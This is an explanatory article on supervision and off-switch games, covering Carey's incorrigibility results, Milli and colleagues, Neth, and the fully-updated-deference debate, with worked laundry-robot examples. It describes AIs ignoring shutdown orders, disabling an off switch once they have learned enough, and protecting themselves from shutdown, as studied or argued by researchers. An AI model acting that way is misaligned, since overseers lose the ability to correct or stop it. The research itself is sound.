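# Can a human overseer gain from supervising an AI with a misspecified reward?

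## The supervision game and what counts as a gain

A supervision game is a small mathematical model of a person overseeing an AI. On each turn the human tells the AI what to do, the AI decides whether to do it, and the human receives the resulting benefit or harm. The AI may be working from a wrong description of what the human wants, and a single bad action can do far more harm than a good one does good. The question is whether the human can still do better on average by giving the right orders than by leaving the AI switched off.

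Suppose a household robot does the laundry. Nineteen loads in twenty go well, and each saves the owner about 10 dollars' worth of time. The other load contains a wool coat, which the robot boils, leaving the owner 400 dollars worse off. The average load is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 400 = −10.50 dollars, so the owner is worse off on average even though the robot usually helps. If the owner can say "leave that one" and the robot does so, the load with the coat is worth 0 dollars instead of −400, and the average rises to 9.50. If the robot follows every order except the ones about coats, the average stays at −10.50, however good the owner's instructions are.

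Misspecified rewards are common in AI development because developers train models on scores that only approximate what they want. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave language models tasks on which unintended actions could earn a high score, and every model they tested exploited this at a non-negligible rate in most of the eight settings. Anthropic has written that this behaviour, known as reward hacking, becomes harder to reduce in training as models advance. The problem may be shrinking in some places. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) described a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

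### Rewards, strategies and learning from orders

A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The true reward is the function that measures what the human values. The AI acts on the reward function its designers gave it, which is misspecified if it differs from the true reward. A strategy, or policy, is a rule that specifies an action for every situation that could arise, such as "order a cold wash if there is wool in the basket, and order shutdown if the water starts to heat". A strategy's expected reward is the probability-weighted average of the total reward over everything that might happen under it.

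Designers cannot write down every owner's tastes in advance, so these models include a reward parameter, θ, which describes the human's preferences. The human knows θ, and the AI has to infer it. In the laundry case, θ is 1 if the owner cares about woollens and 0 if not. The robot is given formulas for the value of each wash, but not θ itself. A hot wash is worth 1 − 5θ, which is 1 to an owner who doesn't care about woollens and −4 to one who does. A cold wash is worth 0.5 to either.

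It infers θ from the orders by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what a person values from what the person chooses. The Bayesian form starts with a probability for each candidate reward, called the prior, and updates it after each observed choice using Bayes' rule, p(r | D) = p(D | r) p(r) / p(D), where r is a candidate reward and D is the choices so far. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early Bayesian algorithm by Ramachandran and Amir, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from a prior and Bayes' rule.

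One of those ingredients, p(D | r), is a model of how people choose. The usual assumption is that the human is noisily rational, meaning mostly right with occasional slips. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, the central work on these games, Carey (2018) has the AI assume that the human gives the best order with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an order at random, with ε below 0.01. If ε = 0.008, there are two possible orders, and the odds on θ start even, then a careful owner orders a cold wash with probability 0.996, and a careless one does so only by a slip, with probability 0.004. After one order for a cold wash, the robot is 99.6% sure that θ = 1. It now values a hot wash at about −4 and a cold one at 0.5, so it washes cold.

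Now suppose the robot's formula has a sign error, so that a hot wash scores 1 + 5θ. The owner gives the same order, and the robot is again 99.6% sure, correctly, that this owner cares about woollens. But it now values the hot wash at about 6, so it washes the coat hot. More orders would make the robot surer of θ but would not correct the sign error.

### From the off switch to a faulty reward

The model builds on two earlier ones. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a single decision by a robot that is considering an action but is unsure what it is worth to the human. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The paper shows that a robot with an accurate picture of its own uncertainty has no reason to disable the switch when the human chooses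 rationally. It leaves sequences of decisions and errors in the robot's model to later work.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) addressed both, the second only in part, in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their "supervision POMDP", the human gives an order on every turn and the robot learns θ from these orders. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model of step-by-step choice in which some of the relevant facts are hidden, in this case θ. Their human can make mistakes but is less likely to make those with worse consequences, whereas Carey's AI assumes that mistakes are equally likely whatever their consequences. They also tested some errors in the robot's model, such as leaving out features that the human cares about.

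Milli and colleagues measured the "autonomy advantage", which is how much more reward a robot earns by acting on its own estimate than by simply following orders. This differs from the measure used in the laundry case. A robot can do better than a blindly obedient one and still be worse than no robot if the human's orders are bad enough.

Carey changed the earlier supervision model in two ways. In that model, the robot had the right formula and lacked only θ. Carey lets the formula itself be wrong by drawing the AI's reward function at random from a distribution that includes faulty ones. Carey also designates a shutdown action and an off state, to study whether switching the AI off works as a remedy. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Carey was then an assistant research fellow, presents the work as a response to the off-switch game.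 The "CIRL" in Carey's title stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the wider framework in which an AI tries to maximise a human's reward that only the human knows.

### The pieces and the order of play

Carey's name for the result is a "supervision POMDP with imperfection". It has eight parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the laundry case |
|---|---|---|
| World states | Every situation the game can be in, including a starting one | Basket full, water heating, load finished, robot off |
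| Terminal states | States that end the game, one of which is the off state | Load finished, robot off |
| Button states | Non-terminal states in which the shutdown action is available | Water heating |
| Actions | Everything the AI can do, including the shutdown action | Wash hot, wash cold, carry on, switch off |
| Reward parameters | The possible values of θ, which does not change during play | The owner cares about woollens, or does not |
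| True reward function | A number for each state, action and value of θ | 1 − 5θ for a hot wash, 0.5 for a cold one |
| Transition function | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | A hot wash leads to heating water |
| Starting distribution | The joint probability of θ and of the AI's reward function | How common careful owners are, and how common faulty robots are |

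The game begins with a single draw of both θ and the AI's reward function from the starting distribution. In Carey's own games, the two are independent. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the AI gets the correct reward function nine times out of ten.

Then, at each time t, the human sees the state sₜ and recommends an action oₜ. The AI sees the state and the recommendation, and performs an action aₜ, which can be the recommended one or any other available in that state. The state, the action and θ determine the reward rₜ₊₁ that the human receives, and the transition function gives the next state sₜ₊₁. If that state is terminal, play stops. Otherwise the human recommends another action.

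The human can order a shutdown, and the AI can carry it out, only in button states. So the AI cannot be shut down on any path through the game that contains no button state.

The human knows θ and sees the state, but is not told which reward function the AI received. The human may infer it if the AI takes an action that a sound AI would never take. The AI knows its own reward function and sees the states and the orders. It does not see the rewards as they come in, so it cannot learn from a disaster on an earlier turn.

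Most importantly, the AI does not know that its reward may be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, states this explicitly and adds that the AI has the correct prior over θ. The AI is therefore properly uncertain about θ but completely certain that its reward function is correct. When an order surprises it, it can infer that θ is not what it thought or that the human made a mistake, but not that its reward function is faulty. It treats an order to shut down as evidence like any other, which it weighs and may ignore. Carey's exception is the hard-coded override, a shutdown order that takes effect regardless of the AI's reward.

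These games are easier to solve than most two-player games because the AI keeps a fixed model of how the human gives orders, whatever the human actually does. Once its reward function has been drawn at random, its response to any sequence of states and orders is also fixed, except for ties. The human therefore doesn't have to outguess an opponent who is trying to do the same. In a small game, one can calculate the value of each of the human's strategies.

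### What counts as a gain

Carey asks of each game whether the human has any policy with a positive expected reward. The expected total true reward under a policy π, written V(π), is averaged over the draw of θ and the AI's reward function, and over everything that happens afterwards. The human can gain if V(π) > 0 for at least one π.

The search covers every strategy, including dishonest ones. The AI assumes that orders reflect the human's preferences apart from rare slips, and the human may exploit that by ordering something unwanted to get something wanted. A "no" is therefore a much stronger result than a "yes". Better operator training or more cunning orders cannot reverse a "no", whereas a "yes" means only that a winning strategy exists, and a real overseer might never find it.

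Four claims sound alike here and need separating:

- Some strategy gains: V(π) > 0 for at least one π.
- No strategy loses: V(π) ≥ 0 for every π.
- The human does not lose: V(π) ≥ 0 for the strategy that the human in fact follows.
- The AI obeys: it does what the human orders, whatever that turns out to be worth.

A perfectly obedient laundry robot with a careful owner makes a gain possible, because the owner can order cold washes. But the same owner can also order a hot wash by mistake and lose the coat, so neither obedience nor the existence of a winning strategy protects a human who plays a different one. A gain does not require obedience either, since a robot that ignores all orders and always washes cold is worth 0.5 a load. A robot that switches itself off as soon as it leaves the box cannot leave its owner worse off under any strategy, but no strategy gains from it.

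Published results concern different items on this list. Carey's negative results are that no strategy gains, so every strategy is worth zero or less. They do not imply that every strategy loses, and one of Carey's games comes out at exactly zero. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call an AI's policy "beneficial" if the human's expected utility is at least zero, meaning that the human does not lose. They define obedience separately, as shutting down with certainty whenever the human requests it. Milli and colleagues measure obedience by the probability that the robot follows an order.

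### Why zero means off

Zero separates gain from loss because it is the value of leaving the AI off. The supervision game starts with the AI already running, so the human has no move that keeps it off from the start. Comparing V(π) with zero shows whether starting it was a good idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also gave the switched-off outcome a value of zero, "without loss of generality". Carey and Everitt explain that this is harmless because one can shift any utility function up or down until zero marks the required level.

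The shift must reflect the human's real alternative, and it can change the answer. The laundry figures compared the robot with an owner who washes by hand. Suppose the owner breaks a wrist and the only alternative is a laundry service that leaves them 15 dollars a load worse off than washing by hand did. Off is now worth −15, so the coat-boiling robot, at −10.50 a load without any supervision, is better by 4.50. Adding 15 to every complete outcome, including the switched-off one, returns off to zero and shows the robot as a gain, although the robot and its fault are unchanged. Adding 15 on every turn would be a mistake, because it would make long games look better than short ones. A verdict that the human cannot gain always depends on what the human would do without the AI, and an overseer with a poor alternative should accept risks that one with a good alternative should refuse.

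An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. A $400 loss may be an annoyance to one owner and a month's food to another. Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already includes any aversion to risk, so an owner who dreads losing $400 would assign that loss a utility below −400.

Assigning shutdown a value of zero also assumes that switching the robot off partway through a task, with the machine half full of water, is no worse for the human than never switching it on. In Carey's games, the shutdown action gives the human a reward of zero, but outside the games stopping partway may do a good deal of harm. Carey and Everitt point out that an AI could obey every shutdown order and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, until a sensible human no longer wants to give the order. By then, shutdown is worth less than zero, and the human may do best to keep the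 AI running even though it would have been better never to start it.

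## When the AI's model of the human's reward is correct

A human can gain from supervising an AI whose reward formula and probabilities are correct. The proof takes only a few lines in the simplest case, the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In this game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for the human's decision. The action is worth U to the human, and switching the robot off is worth 0, whether the human or the robot does it. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot shares the human's goal, so it picks the option with the highest expected value for the human.

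### Why waiting pays

A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting therefore gives the human max(U, 0), meaning U or 0, whichever is larger. For every value of U, this is at least as much as U and at least as much as 0. The same must hold on average, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can do without the human. Waiting is never worse, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch. The human's expected reward cannot fall below zero, and it is above zero whenever the action has any chance of being good for the human.

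Waiting for the human to decide improves on acting immediately by the average harm the human blocks, and on switching off by the average benefit the human allows. A robot that assigns some probability to both harm and benefit therefore strictly prefers to wait, even if it is 99% sure the action is good.

Suppose U is +2 or −50 with equal probability. The options are then worth:

- acting: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−50) = −24
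- switching off: 0
- waiting: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

Without the human, the robot could do no better than switch itself off. The whole gain of 1 comes from the human's ability to tell the good case from the bad one.

### Humans who make mistakes

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, regardless of the stakes, they approve a good action with probability 1 − e, which contributes 0.5 × (1 − e) × 2 = 1 − e. They approve a bad one with probability e, which contributes 0.5 × e × (−50) = −25e. The expected value of waiting is the sum, 1 − 26e, which reaches zero at e = 1/26, or about 3.8%. Such a low error rate removes the gain because one harmful action cancels the benefit of 25 good ones.

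If the human's error rate is above 3.8%, a robot that knows the rate switches itself off, so the human gets 0 and doesn't lose. The human can lose only if the robot misjudges this rate. For example, a robot that expects errors 1% of the time waits, because it estimates that waiting is worth 0.74. If the human actually errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth −1.6.

A constant error rate is a pessimistic assumption, since people tend to take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the human as allowing the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic human. With β = 2, the human wrongly blocks the +2 action 27% of the time but almost never allows the −50 action, so waiting is worth 0.73. This human errs in 13% of cases overall, more than three times the constant error rate that removed the gain. Supervision still helps because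 nearly all the errors block the +2 action, and each of those loses only 2.

The opposite case is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give as an example of a robot that should not offer its passenger an off switch. They derive a formula for such trade-offs when the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

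Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′(U) measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value U, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do (σ² is small), a wrong stop would lose a lot of value (|μ| is large), and the toddler's decisions barely depend on U (π′ is close to zero). Δ is therefore negative.

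Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the value to the human peaks when the robot's variance is correct, even though Δ grows with σ². A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies defers more and accomplishes less, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumptions about normal distributions and the shape of the error curve. They showed that five numbers determine the robot's best choice, whatever its beliefs and however the human errs. Let p be the probability that the action is good, g its average benefit when it is good, and L its average harm when it is bad. Let r₊ be the chance that the human decides correctly about a good action and r₋ the chance that they decide correctly about a bad one. Then:

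- acting is worth pg − (1 − p)L
- waiting is worth p r₊ g − (1 − p)(1 − r₋)L
- switching off is worth 0

The printed theorem has r₋ where the proof correctly has 1 − r₋. Acting without asking is better than waiting exactly when p(1 − r₊)g is greater than (1 − p)r₋L, that is, when the benefit the human would wrongly block exceeds the harm they would rightly block.

In the example, waiting is worth r₊ − 25(1 − r₋). An overseer who blocks every bad action and half of the good ones gains 0.5. One who allows every good action loses on average if they also allow more than 4% of the bad ones. When harms are much larger than benefits, an overseer should therefore be much more willing to block a good action than to allow a bad one.

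### Orders over many rounds

The off-switch game contains a single yes-or-no decision, but in a supervision game the human gives an order every round. Milli and colleagues show when a robot helps the human by departing from those orders. In their simplified game, the robot's action in one round doesn't affect the next, and the reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, with weights θ. After each order, the robot updates its beliefs about θ and takes the action that is best for the average θ under those beliefs.

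Theorem 1 of Milli and colleagues states that a robot that chooses the option with the highest expected reward, given everything it has seen, including the human's order, earns at least as much on average in every round as one that simply obeys. This is because obeying the order is always one of its options. The two robots earn the same on average only if the first one always obeys, which Milli and colleagues prove happens exactly when the human is rational.

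A laundry robot with the correct reward formula can benefit its owner by disobeying. The reward is 1 − 5θ for a hot wash and 0.5 for a cold one, and the robot starts with even odds on whether θ is 0 or 1. The owner orders a cold wash for one load and a hot wash for the next. One of these orders must have been a mistake, but the robot can't tell which, so its odds are even again. Following the latest order would give an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5, so the robot disobeys and washes cold, which is better by 2 on average. This loses 0.5 if the owner is careless about clothes (θ = 0), but it avoids ruining a careful owner's coat (θ = 1).

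The argument behind Theorem 1 also rules out an average loss if the robot has the option of doing nothing on every round and that option is worth 0. The robot would choose it over any option with a negative expected value. If every option is harmful, the theorem guarantees only that the robot picks the least harmful one.

The theorem's guarantee also holds only if the human behaves as the robot's model predicts. In the off-switch game, a prankster who approves everything gets −24 from a robot that expects a rational human, even though the robot's beliefs about U are perfect. In terms of the four claims distinguished earlier, these proofs show that the human doesn't lose with the strategy they actually follow, provided the robot has modelled it correctly, but they don't show that every strategy avoids a loss.

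### What the proofs assume

Both theorems need all of the following:

- The prior is correct, so the robot starts with the right probabilities for what the human might want.
- The reward family is correct, so some value of θ turns the robot's formula into the true reward.
- The robot maximises expected reward.
- The robot updates by conditionalisation, that is, by Bayes' rule.
- The human is rational enough for their choices to be informative, and the robot knows how rational they are.

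Carey challenges the first two assumptions. If the prior or the formula is wrong, the robot forms wrong beliefs, and disobeying orders can then reduce the reward. Milli and colleagues found this in their simulations, which had ten actions and ten features. A robot whose formula left out features that mattered to the human could do worse than an obedient robot, while one with superfluous features still did better. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err towards including more features.

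"Should Robots be Obedient?" also proposes a check in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while testing how often its own estimate would have led to the same action. If agreement is poor, it goes on obeying. The check raised the reward when the robot's model was missing features and did not lower it in the long run when the model was complete. Carey replies that a system built to notice some errors in its model remains uncorrectable when the model has others. To cover every error, Carey argues, the system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and Bayesian reasoning on that scale is intractable. Carey gives a sign error in the reward formula as an example of what can go wrong.

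Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, assumes that the robot's reward family is correct and questions the other premises of the off-switch proof. That proof closely resembles the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will conditionalise on what it learns. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can reasonably refuse free information, because the information might mislead it. Many people weigh risks this way, and designers may want an AI to reflect those preferences.

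Conditionalisation is also computationally hard in general, so real systems will only approximate it. Neth argues that an agent which gives any nonzero probability to updating wrongly will face some situation in which refusing information maximises its expected utility. The argument removes the guarantee but gives little indication of how often such situations would occur.

Neth's other argument is easier to put into numbers. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks and Alice always answers correctly, she approves 90% of the time, the booking is then worth 45 on average, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Now let her answer mislead Rob with probability ε, because of a bad line,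 a slip or self-deception. Asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε,

which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. At ε = 2%, Rob would do best to book even after hearing a refusal, since the refusal is quite likely to be an error and the booking is still worth nearly 3 on average.

This example shows that the off-switch theorem does not prove that robots will always defer. But if Rob's prior is right, Alice gets 40 on average from a robot that ignores her, which is more than she would get from one that asks. Neth accepts that Rob is being rational but replies that deference was supposed to remove the need to get the prior right.

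The +2 or −50 example illustrates this. Suppose the action is equally likely to be good or bad, but the robot is 99.9% sure it is good, and the human errs 3% of the time. The robot estimates an average reward of 1.948 from acting and about 1.937 from waiting, so it acts. The human actually gets −24 on average, when waiting would have given 0.22. If the human never erred, the robot would have waited despite its bad prior. The theorem's tolerance of overconfidence depends on the human being almost perfect, so a designer cannot rely on it with real people.

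### When the robot has to learn from data

In the original off-switch game, the robot's beliefs about U are part of the set-up. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the robot form these beliefs from the human's past choices. They use the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, in which a person chooses between acts and each act's outcome depends on the state of the world. In their customer-service example, the acts are to refund a customer at once, to refuse, or to ask for the product back. The state of the world includes whether the product is faulty and whether the customer is lying.

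The robot sees a list of such choices, works out a probability distribution over the utility functions that could lie behind them, and proposes an act. It can then carry out the act, do nothing or defer. Its best choice depends on the human's reliability and on its own uncertainty:

| | Robot certain of the human's utility | Robot uncertain of it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
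| Human who sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if the human's knowledge is worth more than their errors cost |

A robot that works with a single best estimate behaves as if it were certain, and it never deferred in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences to learn from. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty did defer in some of the runs. They calculated that uncertainty with one of three methods, and the rough approximations to Bayes' rule led to nearly the same decisions as a more exact method. This is mild evidence against one of Neth's worries, though the problems were small and the prior was correct.

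Benavoli and colleagues also argue that it is unrealistic to model people as having a complete and consistent ranking of their options. Someone who cares about both cost and fairness may be unable to rank two acts. If forced to choose, they may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and a robot that assumes a single utility function will treat this as error. Developers who train language models on human preferences usually ask people to pick one of two answers, which doesn't distinguish mistakes from real conflicts of values. A robot trained on such data may underestimate its overseer's reliability and defer too little.

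When the robot's model of the human's reward is correct, the human gains nothing from the dishonest orders that Carey's search allows. They do best by stating their preferences honestly, because the robot uses whatever it learns to serve them.

### An AI that has finished learning

Under the off-switch theorem, the robot's deference depends on whether it has something left to learn from the human. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, presents this as an obstacle to using uncertainty to keep an AI correctable. An AI unsure of its goal could let humans shut it down because they know more about that goal, but it could do better by learning what they know and then pursuing the goal itself.

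In the off-switch game, this amounts to a fourth option, in which the robot disables the switch, learns U by observing the human in other ways, and then decides. If it learns U exactly and without losing any utility, it acts in the good case and stops in the bad one, which is worth 1. Waiting for a human who errs 2% of the time is worth 0.48, so the robot prefers to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the human's decision being the only source of information.

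If the robot has learned the human's actual reward, the human is better off, because they get 1 instead of 0.48 and lose a switch that they would only have misused. The danger is a robot that learns everything its model allows and still ends up with the wrong goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post explaining the dispute, describes an AI meant to satisfy human preferences whose goal has become to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Because it is unsure of the colour, it has a reason to keep humans around, but that reason disappears once they tell it the colour is red.

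Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, replied in the same post that this AI is certain of something false, which could happen only if its prior gave zero probability to everything humans really want. An AI with a broad prior would keep learning, act cautiously and ask permission. He added that even if the prior excluded the true utility function but included one that was 0.1% different, humans would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had.

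Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, answered that an AI will stop asking once further evidence is no longer worth the effort of gathering it, even if the AI is still uncertain. It can foresee that moment and protect itself from shutdown well beforehand. He thinks any learning rule people now know how to write would leave the AI's final estimate far from what humans value, and by then the AI would not let them edit the rule.

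According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the crux is whether the AI can end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell's 99.9% is about right if the two utility functions differ by only a tiny amount for every possible outcome. It doesn't follow if they only look similar when written down. A sign error changes a single character, and it turned the boiled coat from the worst outcome into the best. So as long as the premises hold, fully updated deference threatens the human's control but not the human's gain. When they fail, the human needs control, and the robot's uncertainty may no longer provide it.

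### What is provable in 2026

The off-switch theorem shows that deference is valuable, but not that a robot can understand its orders quickly or compute a good response to them. Two papers from July 2026 address these problems for assistance games, a newer name for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show that a robot with the right reward formula can still be impossible to correct in the time available. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the human going first. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

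A literal robot assumes that the human acts as if building alone. Suppose the human first places a block at the side, which someone building A would always do and someone building B would do half the time. If the robot's prior probability for A was b, its posterior is 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.2, the posterior is one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the human starts with the top block instead, the robot completes B from the side. A human who wants A therefore cannot get it, however rational they are, whenever the robot's prior probability for B is more than two thirds.

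A pragmatic robot assumes that the human is choosing moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B could make that clear by starting with the top block, so the robot infers A when the human places a block at the side. It builds the right shape whatever prior it starts with. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy in every "action-separable" game, where each goal has its own distinguishing move and the human loses nothing by making it. Computing the strategy takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of human moves times the number of robot moves.

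In the block game with b = 0.2, the literal robot earns an average of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points and the pragmatic robot earns 2. The human gains on average from either, but someone with an unusual goal gets nothing with the literal robot. The pragmatic robot does better only if the human really is signalling. If the human builds as if alone, half of those who want B start at the side and the robot misreads them, which lowers its average to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. The literal robot still earns 1.6 with this human. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot is still worth having because it leaves the human more able to steer.

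Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a human and an assistant who play many rounds and have to develop a common code as they go. The human's preference may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. After each round the assistant also sees the reward, which Carey's AI never does. They give the first learning methods for this setting that provably run in a reasonable time. In the long run, these methods earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of strategies would have earned (e is now Euler's number). No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are equal, and most experts believe they are not.

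These rewards all lie between 0 and 1, so any share of the best result looks like a gain. The same share can be a loss when switching off is worth zero and some outcomes are far worse. In the game with rewards of +2 and −50, the best pair of strategies earns 1 a round. If the rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, switching off is worth about 0.96 and the best pair earns about 0.98. The guaranteed 63 per cent of that is about 0.62, which is a loss of nearly 18 a round on the original scale. The learning methods may do far better than their guarantee, but the guarantee alone doesn't rule out an assistant that its owner should have left switched off, even though its model of the reward is correct.

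## A game the human loses under every strategy

The first game in Carey's paper has no shutdown button, and the AI's only choice that matters is between a risky action, a, and a safe one, a′. The safe action is worth 1 to the human. The risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. The human orders one of the actions before the AI chooses.

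The AI has the correct formula for the risky action nine times in ten. Otherwise its formula has a sign error, 2 + 52θ instead of 2 − 52θ, so when θ = 1 it calculates a payoff of 54 but the human gets −50. Its value for the safe action is correct in both cases.

### The best the human can do

Carey uses a short bound to prove that the human loses under every strategy. There is a 5% chance that the AI is faulty and θ is 1. In that case, the AI takes the risky action whatever the human orders, which contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the human's expected reward. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9. The expected reward is therefore at most −0.6.

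The true figure is lower because the bound counts 2 for the human in cases where only 1 is available. The human knows θ, so a strategy is a choice of order for each value of θ, which gives four strategies. The paper gives only the bound, but the exact values below follow from Carey's payoffs.

| Order if θ = 0 | Order if θ = 1 | Average with a correct AI | Average with a faulty AI | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
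| a | a′ | 1.5 | −24 | −1.05 |
| a′ | a′ | 1 | −24 | −1.5 |
| a | a | −24 | −24 | −24 |
| a′ | a | −24.5 | −24 | −24.45 |

The first row is the honest strategy, in which the human orders the action they want. A correct AI obeys, so the value is 2 or 1, which averages 1.5. A faulty AI always takes the risky action, so the value is 2 or −50, which averages −24. The overall value is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−24) = −1.05. Choosing orders at random only averages the rows, so it can't beat the best one. Deception doesn't help either, because a correct AI already does what an honest human wants and a faulty one ignores the order.

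The two kinds of human get very different results. A human with θ = 0 gets 2 from either AI, while one with θ = 1 gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−50) = −4.1, even with perfect orders. If people could decide for themselves whether to switch the AI on, only those with θ = 0 would do so, and the average would be +1. The average of −1.05 applies to somebody who must decide before knowing θ, such as a manufacturer that ships the same robot to every customer.

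### Why no order helps

Let p be the probability the AI gives to θ = 1 after hearing the order. The faulty AI values the risky action a at 2 + 52p, which is at least 2, and the safe action a′ at 1, so it always takes the risky action. Under its formula, a dominates a′, meaning that a is better for every value of θ, so no evidence about θ can change the AI's choice.

This AI doesn't even learn anything about θ from the order. It interprets orders by using its own formula to work out which order a person with each θ should prefer. Under the faulty formula everyone should prefer a, so the AI takes an order for a′ to be a slip. Slips are equally likely for both values of θ, so p stays at 0.5. The same happens to the laundry robot with the sign error if it also interprets orders with its faulty formula. It stays at even odds on whether the owner cares about woollens, instead of becoming 99.6%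 sure, and it still boils the coat.

Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their lemma shows that a robot that acts on an estimate of θ will carry out an order only if some possible θ makes that order the best option. The lemma holds however the robot arrives at its estimate, so neither more orders nor a better learning method would get the faulty AI to take the safe action.

If θ is 0, the human orders the risky action, the AI takes it, and both are satisfied, so the fault never shows. If θ is 1, the human orders the safe action, sees the AI do the opposite, and can work out that the formula is wrong, because a correct AI would never respond that way. By then, the human has no move that can make use of the discovery.

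### How far a correct AI trusts its orders

The figure of 1.5 for a correct AI assumes that the AI obeys an order to take the risky action. It obeys only if it trusts the human enough, because a mistaken order could lead to a loss of 50. Carey therefore limits ε, the probability the AI assigns to the human giving orders at random, to less than 1%.

With two possible orders, half of all random orders are right by luck, so a wrong order has probability ε/2. After hearing an order for a, a correct AI therefore gives θ = 1 a probability of ε/2 and values the risky action at

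2 − 52 × ε/2 = 2 − 26ε.

This is more than 1, the value of the safe action, as long as ε is below 1/26, or about 3.8%. At that threshold, about 1.9% of orders are wrong. At ε = 1%, the risky action is worth 1.74 to the AI, so the AI obeys. It has a much stronger reason to obey an order for a′, since the risky action then looks worth nearly −50.

If ε were above 3.8%, a correct AI would play safe whatever the human ordered. The human would then get 1 from it instead of 1.5, and the best overall value would fall to −1.5. Carey's limit therefore helps the human. The human loses this game even though a correct AI is as useful as it can be.

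The threshold comes from averaging over both values of θ. An AI could instead act on the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the value of θ that makes the orders it has heard most probable. It would then obey an order for a at any ε below 100%, because θ = 0 would always be the better explanation. Milli and colleagues prove a similar result in their own model, where a robot using this estimate takes the same actions even if it misjudges how error-prone the human is. But the estimate makes the robot disregard a small chance of a large loss, and it doesn't fix the sign error, under which every θ leads to the risky action.

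### Errors that do no harm

Some errors in the formula do not hurt the human. Suppose the faulty AI values the risky action at −50 + 52θ, so it expects the action to be worth −50 if θ is 0 and 2 if θ is 1. When a human with θ = 0 orders a, the AI concludes that θ is almost certainly 1, values the risky action at about 2, and takes it. When a human with θ = 1 orders a′, the AI concludes that θ is 0 and avoids the risky action. The AI is wrong about θ every time but still follows every order, so the human keeps the full 1.5.

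The AI uses θ only to turn orders into actions. This error makes it misread the order and then misjudge what that kind of human wants, and the two mistakes cancel out.

Even reversing the whole reward function is harmless here. The AI would then value the risky action a at −2 + 52θ and the safe action a′ at −1, so a human with θ = 0 should want a′ and one with θ = 1 should want a. If ordered to take a, the AI infers that θ = 1 and does so. Carey's sign error does damage because it reverses only one of the two terms, so that under the AI's formula no human could sensibly want the safe action.

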